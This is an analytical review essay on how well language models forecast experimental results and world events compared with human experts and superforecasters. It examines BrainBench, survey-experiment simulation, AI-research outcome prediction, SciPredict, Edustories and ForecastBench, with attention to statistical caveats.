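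These tests show that the models used the rest of the abstract, but not how they used it. The hopeful interpretation is that they predicted the result from the background and methods. They may also have detected inconsistencies between a false result and text the editor had left unchanged, such as a conclusion that still describes a drug as promising. The editing rules prohibited such inconsistencies, but some may have remained. Removing or swapping the context eliminates them along with the methods, so accuracy would fall under either interpretation.

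Smaller clues could survive careful editing. Authors choose words to suit their results, and a "surprisingly" or a "but not" may fit the original finding better than its opposite. They also write the background after seeing the data, so an abstract that opens with the role of inhibition in epilepsy probably reports something about inhibition. These clues don't make the comparison unfair, because experts could use them too. But they probably make BrainBench easier than forecasting an experiment's result from a plan written before the data came in.

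The token-by-token analysis in the preprint by Luo and colleagues gives some support to the hopeful interpretation. On many abstracts, the model favoured the true version from the first altered token and still did at the end. Its prediction at that first token depends only on the text before the change, usually the background and methods, so a clue accidentally left in the conclusion cannot have helped. I would not put much weight on this, because guessing would also be right about half the time at that token.

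A better test would end each abstract immediately after the first altered result. Another would have editors also reword the true version without changing its meaning, so that both versions showed signs of editing. If accuracy stayed about the same in both tests, editing clues would be a poor explanation of the scores.

### Published results and true results

BrainBench counts an answer as right if it matches the published abstract, and published findings are sometimes wrong. *A large-scale in silico replication of ecological and evolutionary studies* reports that large replication projects in several disciplines have reproduced only about half of the statistically significant effects they tested. It adds that a failed replication does not prove the original finding was a fluke, because the new study may have been too small or missed the effect by chance.

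Parts of neuroscience have this problem. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of more than 500 studies, concludes that far too much of the research produces false positives, and criticises the studies for low statistical power and rarely registering their plans in advance. *Gray matter correlates of childhood maltreatment lack replicability* reports that published links between maltreatment and brain structure mostly failed to replicate across several groups of people. It mentions pressure to publish, a bias towards positive results and flexible methods of analysis as general causes of such failures. We don't know how many of the 200 BrainBench results would replicate. The test covers laboratory work on cells and circuits as well as brain imaging, and replication rates could differ a lot between them.

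If some published results are wrong, a model could outscore someone who knew the truth about the brain. Suppose 30 of 100 published results are flukes, with no real effect in either direction. Someone who knew the true effect in every study would get the other 70 right and half of the 30 by guessing, for a score of 85%. To score higher, a model would have to predict which way the flukes went. It could do that if researchers tend to publish flukes that agree with the prevailing theory and leave the others unpublished. The extra points would then come from correctly predicting reported effects that don't exist in the brain.

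Simply preferring positive findings would not help a model much, though, because in many BrainBench pairs both versions report an effect and differ only in its direction or location. To gain from publishing habits on these pairs, a model would have to learn which effects neuroscientists expect, which would take detailed knowledge of the field. But a model with this knowledge would also repeat the field's shared mistakes.

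Love concluded that much of science is not truly novel, but this does not explain why new results resemble old ones. The brain may work in regular ways, so that new experiments confirm what old ones found. Or researchers and reviewers may be more willing to accept results that look familiar. BrainBench scores would be high in either case.

Two other lines of work come closer to separating them, but neither does so conclusively. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) predicts that language models overestimate the chance that an experiment will succeed, because failures are scarce in the literature they learned from. It proposes taking 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from a public registry, giving models only what was known when each trial began, and comparing their estimates with the outcomes. The design is good because registries include trials that failed and the descriptions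 do not depend on the result. The paper does not report running this test.

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tried to predict replication. They used models to simulate the participants in 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. Nine of the studies had replicated and five had not. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 score of 77%, while GPT-4o reached 67%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. If "replicable" is the positive label, calling all 14 studies replicable would score 78%, slightly above the best model. With so few studies, the result is little evidence of whether models can distinguish true findings from merely published ones.

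A version of BrainBench built from replications could give more evidence about what information produced the scores. It would use findings that a large, still unpublished study had overturned, and test whether a model favoured the original result or the new one. A model that had mainly learned publishing habits should favour the original.

### Reading backwards

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) tested whether the models need to read an abstract in its normal order. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on the same neuroscience papers with every character reversed, so that "brain" became "niarb" and each paper began with its last letter. They built a separate tokenizer for the reversed text and reversed the BrainBench abstracts as well. For comparison, they trained models of the same sizes on normal text.

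The backward models were slightly more accurate than the forward ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both directions, the 124-million-parameter models matched the human experts and the 774-million-parameter models beat them. The backward models had higher perplexity, meaning they were worse at predicting the text overall, but they still chose the right version about as often as the forward models.

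Perplexity depends on the probability of the whole text, which should be the same whichever end a model starts from. A backward model can therefore do well even though it processes the conclusion first and the methods last. Suppose half the abstracts in a small field use a certain method and 60% of those report an increase. The chance that an abstract has both is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. We can also start with the result. If 40% of all abstracts report an increase and 75% of those use the method, the chance is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 again. BrainBench therefore measures how well a result and a method fit together. A model can do well by learning which results follow from a method, or by learning how common each result is and which methods tend to lead to it.

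*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proves this for any order of tokens, including a random shuffle. It also finds two faults in the original experiment. The texts had no marker at the start, so the forward models never scored the first token and the backward models never scored the last. The forward and backward models also used different tokenizers, so they scored different sequences of tokens.

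The researchers corrected both faults and trained 27 new GPT-2 models, three for each combination of three sizes and three token orders (forward, backward and shuffled). The shuffle rearranged the positions in the same way every time, so a model could in principle learn it. Forward and backward models again did about equally well on BrainBench, so the main finding held. The 2024 study had also reported that backward models agreed less than forward models with the experts about which items were difficult, but the new experiment found no meaningful difference, with correlations of 0.12 for forward models and 0.10 for backward models.

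In theory, all three orders should give a passage the same perplexity. Forward and backward models came close, with a correlation above 0.99. Forward models always did slightly better, and their advantage grew with size. The shuffled models had much higher perplexity. The researchers link this to self-attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets when a model predicts the next one. Forward and backward models gave extra weight to neighbouring tokens and to those at the far end of the text. The shuffled models spread their attention more widely, especially in the early and middle layers.

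Reversing a text keeps neighbouring words together, while shuffling scatters them. The likely explanation is that these models learn better when related words are close together. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured attention but did not change it to see whether perplexity improved.

Luo and Love (2025) write in *Backwards Compatible*, a blog post about this work, that the models learned effectively from forward, backward and "even shuffled sequences to some extent". The claim about shuffled text rests on perplexity alone, and the models trained on shuffled text did badly on that measure. They could not be tested on BrainBench, because the shuffle applies to a full window of text and many abstracts are too short to fill one. We therefore don't know whether a model trained on shuffled neuroscience text could pick the right results.

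One can take the backward result as a sign of robust knowledge. If a drug quietens a circuit, that connection is present in the papers whichever way we read them, and a model that has learned it should do well in both directions. On this view, the scores depend on the content of neuroscience and not on normal English word order.

Luo, Ramscar and Love instead see the models as general pattern learners that can learn from almost any input with enough structure. They warn against treating success on language tasks as evidence of human-like processing, but they also reject the idea that the models are mere "stochastic parrots". Their interpretation is about how the models learn, and a general pattern learner could still acquire robust knowledge of neuroscience. We would expect equal scores in both directions whether a model had learned how circuits work or only which words go together in papers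 about circuits.

Changing the content of the training text would be more informative than changing its order. Luo, Sun and Love planned to test whether training on neighbouring fields such as psychology affects the BrainBench score. A stricter test would be to train a small model only on psychology. If it did nearly as well as one trained on neuroscience, much of the score would come from how scientists write up experiments in general. If its accuracy fell to about 50%, the models would have to be using something specific to neuroscience.

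## Do language models beat experts at predicting other experiments?

BrainBench tests only neuroscience, using only choices between two abstracts, so the models' 18-point lead might be specific to that field or format. Researchers have run similar comparisons in social science, machine learning, the natural sciences and education, and the lead was mostly smaller. A model beat the experts on one test, the two were about level on others, and the experts won on one.

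### Social science

The largest comparison is a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 experimental effects. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts, such as two arguments for a policy, and then ask everyone the same questions. The original researchers had preregistered all 70 studies, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. Preregistration reduces one of BrainBench's problems, because researchers who have committed to an analysis have less room to present a chance result as a finding.

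The team did not ask GPT-4 for the effects directly. It gave the model a profile of an imaginary American, one of the experimental texts and a survey question with its response scale, and asked how that person would answer. The profiles gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to an article in a German newspaper, taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. Many such profiles make up a simulated sample for each version of the experiment, and the predicted effect is the difference between two averages:

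predicted effect = average simulated answer after the treatment text − average simulated answer after the control text

Suppose the question measures support for a carbon tax from 0 to 100. Three simulated people answer 30, 50 and 70 after the control text, an average of 50. After an argument for the tax, they answer 36, 55 and 77, an average of 56, so the predicted effect is 6 points. If real people average 40 and 43, the simulation has overstated support by 10 points in the first condition and 13 in the second, but its predicted effect is off by only 3. Errors that are the same in both conditions cancel out, so a model can misjudge how popular a policy is and still predict fairly well how much an argument will change support for it.

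GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different version of the archive. It said the model equalled or surpassed human forecasters. The *Nature* version makes a weaker claim, that GPT-4's accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts.

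GPT-4 is unlikely to have simply remembered the results, because the correlation remained high for the many studies that were neither published nor publicly posted by its training cutoff. The correlation also remained high for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Other researchers can keep using these models to repeat the work, whereas a company can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice, as the economist Bickley points out in a commentary on the study.

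The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. One possible reason is that a simulated respondent always takes in the text, while a real one may skim it. According to taz, human forecasts were also too large, so the problem is not unique to models. Researchers who rely on such predictions could still recruit too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 390 people per group. If the model predicts 0.4, the researcher would recruit only about 100 per group and miss the real effect about seven times in ten. Halving every prediction would help, but only if the model exaggerates the effects in new experiments by the same factor as in old ones.

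Bickley also mentions that accuracy was good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. A national average can hide larger errors for some groups.

For the 70 experiments, the *Nature* study compares the model with pooled human forecasts. It compares the model with pooled expert forecasts on a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The model's correlations were lower there but comparable to the experts', so the study does not show that the model beats experts.

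We should expect lower correlations from megastudies even if a forecaster is equally accurate on them. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome, for example twenty messages that all encourage vaccination, so the effects tend to be similar in size. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to the true effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is 4/√(4² + 2²) = 0.89. If their standard deviation is 1 point, the same errors give a correlation of 1/√(1² + 2²) = 0.45. But the megastudies also included field experiments, and GPT-4 may be worse at predicting what people do than what they say in a survey.

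Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had already found a tie on a much smaller scale. They used a study of anger at work in which 7,665 participants from 23 countries saw a man or a woman respond to an incident, either angrily or not. The participants then rated the person on six traits: competence, warmth, dominance, assertiveness, status and being out of control. The models predicted how much anger changed each rating, separately for male and female participants and for male and female targets, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 effects. None of these had been published when the models made their forecasts.

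The team separately averaged 50 forecasts from GPT-4, 43 usable ones from the older GPT-3.5, and those of 119 researchers. The average forecasts' correlations with the real effects were 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the researchers and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. Individual GPT-4 forecasts also had a higher median correlation than individual researchers' forecasts (0.79 against 0.67), but the median squared errors were the same.

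These correlations are less impressive than they look. The gender differences were unexpectedly small, so the 24 effects are close to six effects repeated four times, and Lippert and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the traits largely drive the correlations. Their 95% confidence interval for GPT-4, 0.76 to 0.95, treats all 24 effects as independent. With only six independent effects, it would be about 0.28 to 0.99. Anyone who guesses that angry people seem less warm and more out of control would probably predict much of the pattern. In the paper's second study, two groups of participants from a university subject pool reached pooled correlations of 0.92 and 0.84 before receiving any help.

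The experts did predict the size of the effects better than the two university groups. The squared error of their pooled forecast was 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.17 for the university groups. GPT-4's error was 0.03, so it was close to the experts on this measure too, and I find that better evidence of skill than its correlation.

GPT-4 had no special training for any of these tasks. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 social science experiments. The training improved their strongest model's match with the distribution of people's answers by 36% in studies left out of the training. The improvement is in simulating answers, so we can't tell from it whether such a model would beat experts at predicting effects.

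### Machine learning

Outside neuroscience, language models beat experts most clearly at predicting the results of AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave forecasters descriptions of two competing ideas, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of standard tests. Each pair had been compared within a single paper, because differences in set-up can distort comparisons between papers. The right answer was the idea that did better on more of the tests.

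Wen and colleagues consider their task harder than BrainBench because their descriptions leave out all results. At least one idea in each pair was published after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of the OpenAI model they used, GPT-4.1.

In their system, a search program looks for papers from before the cutoff that cover similar ideas or components of the new one, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. A version of GPT-4.1, tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, then makes the prediction from the summaries. In a trial on 600 pairs, summaries of full papers raised the accuracy of untuned GPT-4.1 from 42.0% to 53.0%, while abstracts alone lowered it to 38.8%.

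For the human baseline, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five who knew the topic judged each pair, spending a combined total of over 45 minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of 45 pairs, and the system was right on 64.4%.

Those percentages correspond to 22 and 29 correct answers. A gap of seven pairs could easily be luck if the system and the experts tended to get different pairs wrong. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much more reliable, but no experts attempted that set. So the evidence is strong that the system can predict results in AI research, but only suggestive that it does so better than experts.

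The experts did no better than they would have by tossing a coin, but their answers were not random. Individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. They seem to have shared some opinions about which ideas were promising, but those opinions did not help them predict the results.

Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60.0% for the best expert on each topic, as a ceiling on human performance. This score is almost no evidence of how good the best researchers are, because the experts were selected by their scores on the same pairs, and each topic had only about nine pairs. The best of five independent coin-tossers would average about 69% on nine pairs.

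#### Did the system rely on superficial cues?

Papers usually report that the new method beats the old one, so a model could score well here by picking the newer idea without judging either. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won. The system had a slight bias towards longer descriptions. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not make the system pick it. The system also tended not to pick ideas that were mathematically complex but ineffective, which often misled the human experts.

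They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible cues, of which 289 were usable. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it did not. For 34 cues, such as how specialised an idea was, accuracy fell below 62% when the cue did not point to the winner. The system evidently uses some of these cues, or features correlated with them, but it stays well above 50% without their help. The tests examined one cue at a time, so a system that combined many weak cues could still pass most of the tests. Wen and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out.

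The most demanding test used 33 pairs of ideas from unpublished projects. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, and nothing about the projects had appeared online. The system was right on 21 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but needs a larger sample.

#### What tuning changed

Without tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full set even with the search program, and reasoning models such as o3 scored about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but their scoring rule makes that hard to judge. They asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted an answer as wrong if the model chose differently the second time. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 chose differently on a quarter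 of the pairs, its 52% would mean it was right on 69% of the others. Untuned models may therefore have had some skill that the scores missed because their answers depended on the order of the ideas.

Tuning on the outcomes alone raised GPT-4.1 to 77%. Tuning it instead on those of its own explanations that had led to right answers left it at 48%. The team suspects that explanations from a model that was mostly guessing were often unsound even when the answer was right. Tuning helped the older GPT-3.5 much less, raising it from 45.0% to 53.7%. A weaker model should also have been able to learn a simple shortcut in the data, so its smaller gain is some evidence that there wasn't one.

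*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* repeated the approach with models of 8 billion parameters. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas come from public leaderboards, and each pair concerns one benchmark. Tuning raised Qwen3's accuracy from 20.1% to 77.1%, ahead of an untuned GPT-5 at 61.1%. As before, an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so guessing independently each time would score 25%.

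This shows that a small model can learn the task, but no experts took part for comparison. The main test also didn't require predicting later results. The researchers put ideas from the same years into both the training and test sets, so Qwen3 could have read about many of the test results in its original training. On pairs from outside language processing, dated 2024 or later, the best tuned version scored only 49.1%, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5. On pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues, the best tuned version scored 67.5%, well below the 77% their own system reached.

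Nearly all the tuned models also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version sometimes explained its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict*, from the company Scale AI, tests predictions about laboratory experiments. Its 405 tasks come from papers that appeared after March 31, 2025, in 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Each task describes what the researchers set up and measured. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% require a written prediction and 28% require a number, which must fall within a range that an expert judged acceptable. The models had no access to web search, which they could have used to find the papers.

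The models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts about 20%. This expert baseline is stronger than BrainBench's in one respect, because the team matched experts to questions in their own subfields. Three-quarters of the experts held doctorates.

All these scores are low, and guessing accounts for a good part of them. If each multiple-choice question has one right answer among three or four options, guessing on those questions alone would earn 10 to 13 points of the total. The lowest-scoring model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 14.7%, barely above that. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 25.3%, about 5 points above the experts. The model and the experts seem nearly tied, because with 405 questions either score could be off by about 4 points by chance, and the highest of 15 models' scores is probably a little inflated by luck.

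The 15 models were:

- OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 235B
- DeepSeek-V3

In April 2026, the *SciPredict* leaderboard still listed only these models. The newest of them date from December 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Rerunning the test on newer models would not establish how well they predict, because they may have trained on the papers. Even GPT-5.2 came out more than eight months after the earliest of those papers could have appeared.

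The models had much of the relevant knowledge but were bad at choosing which parts to use, so missing knowledge does not seem to be the main obstacle. Experts wrote out the background facts relevant to each experiment, and each model knew more than 70% of them when asked directly. Adding these facts to the prompt raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, and even facts that a model already knew helped. When the models wrote their own background notes, they usually did worse than with no notes.

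#### Knowing which predictions to trust

Models and experts differed most in how well they judged their own predictions. Both rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts' ratings of confidence and difficulty also tracked their accuracy, but the models' ratings did not.

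Experts' ability to tell which questions they can predict is more valuable than their overall score of 20% suggests. If they had used only the lowest rating, with 5% accuracy, and the highest, with 80%, they would have averaged 20% by rating one question in five as highly predictable (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%). A laboratory could act on only that fifth of the predictions and be right four times out of five. If it relied on a model with the same average accuracy, it couldn't tell which predictions were good and would be wrong four times out of five.

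The models did do better on questions that the experts had rated predictable. So some questions are more predictable than others, for models as well as people, but the models failed to identify which ones. An easy remedy may be to let an expert decide which of a model's predictions deserve attention.

The contrast with BrainBench may arise partly because the two studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues calculated it from each model's internal probabilities and found that it rose with accuracy. In *SciPredict*, the models had to state their confidence in words or numbers. A model's probabilities might contain information about its reliability that its stated ratings lack, but nobody could check this for the commercial models that withhold their probabilities.

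### A case that experts won

For *Edustories*, Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues (2026) collected 1,492 accounts by trainee teachers in Czech schools, each describing a pupil's difficult behaviour, what the teacher did about it and what happened next. Language models read everything except the outcome and predicted whether it was a failure, a partial or short-term success, or a long-term success. Five education experts judged 310 of the cases.

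The experts' accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 64.2%. The best of six models, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reached 58.0%, and the other five scored below every expert. The weakest model scored 45.7%, about the same as always predicting long-term success, which was the outcome in 44.6% of the full collection. The experts correctly identified 72% of long-term successes, compared with 50% for the models. When the experts were wrong, they were typically too hopeful about failures.

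The experts may even have been at a disadvantage. They rated how appropriate each intervention was, from −2 to +2, and the researchers converted those ratings into predicted outcomes. The models predicted the outcomes directly, using whichever of five prompts worked best across the models.

But Štefánik and colleagues tested only fairly small models, open-weight ones with fewer than 100 billion parameters, partly for lack of computing power and partly because schools may not be able to share sensitive records with outside companies. The best expert scored 6 points higher than the best model, a modest lead given that chance can move a score on 310 cases by about 5 points in either direction. The result is good evidence that experts beat small models at this task, but it doesn't show how they would do against the largest ones.

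### Why the lead shrinks

One difference between these tests is whether the forecaster chooses an answer or has to produce one. On the *SciPredict* leaderboard, models did consistently better on multiple-choice questions than on open versions of the same questions. This is the clearest evidence available on the effect of format, because the experiments are the same in both versions.

Open answers explain why scores fall, but not why the gap between models and experts closes. Suppose an answer has to get five independent details right. A model that got each detail right 81.4% of the time, the average for models on BrainBench, would get 36% of the answers right, while an expert at the human average of 63.4% would get 10%. The lead would grow, so something else must have reduced it. The experts in *SciPredict* worked within their own subfields, which probably helped them, and many of the questions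 may have been unpredictable for anyone, which would limit any lead. Models may also be relatively worse at thinking of possible outcomes than at comparing two they are given.

Predicting the direction or ranking of effects is easier than predicting their size. GPT-4 ranked the effects in the survey experiments well but predicted them to be twice their actual size, and models in *SciPredict* generally did worst on questions that required a number. BrainBench and the AI research pairs are the easier kind of test because they don't require models to predict a size. Size matters a great deal when deciding whether an effect is worth paying for, but less when choosing which of two ideas to try first.

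The amount of relevant earlier research probably matters too. Lehr (2024) found that a chatbot could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. The small models tuned on language-processing research lost much of their accuracy in other areas of AI. Accounts of what a teacher did and how the pupil behaved months later are rarer in public text than neuroscience abstracts. However, none of these studies varied only the amount of earlier research. A good test would use BrainBench's format in several fields, some with thousands of closely related papers and some with only a few.

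Training on past outcomes may be as important as any of these. GPT-4.1 rose from about 52% to 77% after training on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons, whereas the models in *SciPredict* and *Edustories* had no such training. Experts spend years seeing which experiments work, so a model without that feedback is in some ways less experienced at forecasting. A model tuned on thousands of laboratory results might beat experts in the natural sciences, where the two are nearly tied, although it would also need to learn when its predictions are likely to be wrong.

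The scores below are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tasks and the human baselines differ.

| Study | What forecasters predicted | Models | People | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Which of two neuroscience abstracts is real | 81.4% (average of 15) | 63.4% (individual experts) | Experts worked outside their specialties |
| Ashokkumar and colleagues, survey experiments | 469 effects | Strong correlation | Similar (pooled forecasts) | Predicted effects about twice too large |
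| Ashokkumar and colleagues, megastudies | 606 effects | Weaker correlation | Comparable (pooled experts) | Effects probably close together |
| Lippert and colleagues | 24 effects of anger | 0.89 (GPT-4), 0.07 (GPT-3.5) | 0.87 (119 researchers, pooled) | Mostly differences between six traits |
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two AI research ideas works better | 64.4% (tuned, with search) | 48.9% (majority of five experts) | Only 45 pairs |
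| *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* | The same, on one benchmark | 77.1% (tuned Qwen3), 61.1% (GPT-5) | None | Main test not forward-looking |
| *SciPredict* | Results in physics, chemistry and biology | 14–26% | About 20% (matched experts) | No models newer than December 2025 |
| *Edustories* | Which of three classroom outcomes followed | 45.7–58.0% | 57.3–64.2% (individual experts) | Only models under 100 billion parameters |

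## Can language models forecast world events as well as the best human forecasters?

Most of the tests of scientific prediction used completed experiments, so the answers already existed when the models made their predictions. Forecasts of future events avoid that problem, and superforecasters, the top performers in forecasting tournaments, provide a strong human comparison. According to an article in the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

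The best AI systems now score about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Most of the direct evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, and Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments. They use different questions, forecasters and scoring rules, but in both cases a clear human lead in 2025 had almost disappeared by mid-2026.

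### ForecastBench

Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo Finance and a database of political violence. Bastani and colleagues give examples from September 2025, including whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre medley swimming record a month later, and whether riots in the Philippines would rise above their recent average. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

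Language models are well suited to dataset questions, because a good forecast mostly requires looking up the current value and working out how often such values change. Market questions more often require judgement about a one-off event, but the two types overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the market questions included whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is a question about a dataset. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this debate.

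The human score is the median forecast of the 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Today's AI systems answer newer questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − difficulty of the question

The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. The adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus this difficulty, so a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. For example, if the market price is 0.5 and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.25. A forecaster who said 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 and an adjusted score of −0.09. If the market price is 0.9 and the event happens, the difficulty is only 0.01, and a forecaster who said 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of +0.03. Dataset questions have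 no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well all the forecasters did on them, allowing for each forecaster's skill on other questions. Market and dataset questions each count for half of the overall score.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

In October 2025, the best model in the rankings was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. GPT-4, released almost two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extended that trend and projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

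In April 2026, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. These scores use the Brier Index, which converts Brier scores to a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named AI system had done before.

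Part of the quick improvement from GPT-4.5 to Cassi came from the system built around the language models. The models in the October 2025 rankings answered a simple prompt and had no access to news, whereas Cassi's system searches for information and combines several models.

The institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The top-ranked system has the highest p-value, so the institute was evidently testing whether the superforecasters were more accurate. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a superforecaster lead at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time, so the result gives no reason to reject the hypothesis.

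But it does not establish equality either, and it is no evidence that the AI is better. Suppose superforecasters are better by 0.01 Brier points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.01. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect their lead only about 26% of the time. Showing that an AI is better would require a lead that is large compared with its uncertainty, while showing practical equality would require an uncertainty small enough to exclude any difference that matters. The institute says that its confidence intervals overlap substantially and fit parity better than an AI lead, which is a fair reading.

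### How a forecasting agent works

A forecasting agent is one or more language models inside a program that gathers information and combines estimates. A typical question from a Metaculus tournament is whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026. Based on the institute's description, Cassi's system would handle it roughly as follows.

1. It generates sub-questions. For this example they might include whether OpenAI has hired banks, and how long similar companies took to file after doing so.
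2. It writes search queries for the sub-questions and retrieves current information.
3. It filters the results, removing those that are irrelevant or out of date.
4. Several language models each produce a forecast from the remaining material.
5. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The last step can take into account the reasoning behind each forecast, which a median cannot. Suppose three models answer 5%, 6% and 30%. The median is 6%. A model that reads the reasoning might move towards 30% if that forecast rests on a news report the others missed, or ignore it if it rests on a misread deadline. But a persuasive, wrong argument could mislead the final model, and some successful agents take the median instead.

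Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes using a commercial agent from FutureSearch to forecast whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the agent had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival company's agent gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. Agreement on one question doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, but the FutureSearch agent was much cheaper and faster than human superforecasters, who can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times article.

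Many agents also correct their probabilities at the end. The usual method, Platt scaling, learns from past questions whether a system's forecasts are too timid or too bold:

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = a × ln[p/(1 − p)] + b

Here p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b are numbers fitted to past results. If a is 1.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1). In a synthesis of its research, Metaculus (2026) reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average.

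Some developers also forbid their models from making extreme forecasts. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.9 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it does not. One mistake, such as misreading a date, could therefore cancel these gains from hundreds of correct forecasts.

Until late 2025, the choice of model mattered more than the program built around it. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which search the internet once, give a model about 30 lines of instructions, and combine five forecasts. The instructions are to consider the time left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these bots came second out of 96. By early 2026, the best one was 18th out of 173, behind more elaborate agents. Metaculus estimates that a good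 program adds as much accuracy as about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

It is harder to say which parts of the program help. Bots that used more research sources tended to score better, but no search provider was consistently best. In early 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, and all eight forecast better at the higher setting, which is good evidence that more reasoning helps. Most of the other advice comes from surveys of developers, whose successful bots differ in many ways at once, making it hard to isolate the effect of any one feature.

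### Professional forecasters against bots

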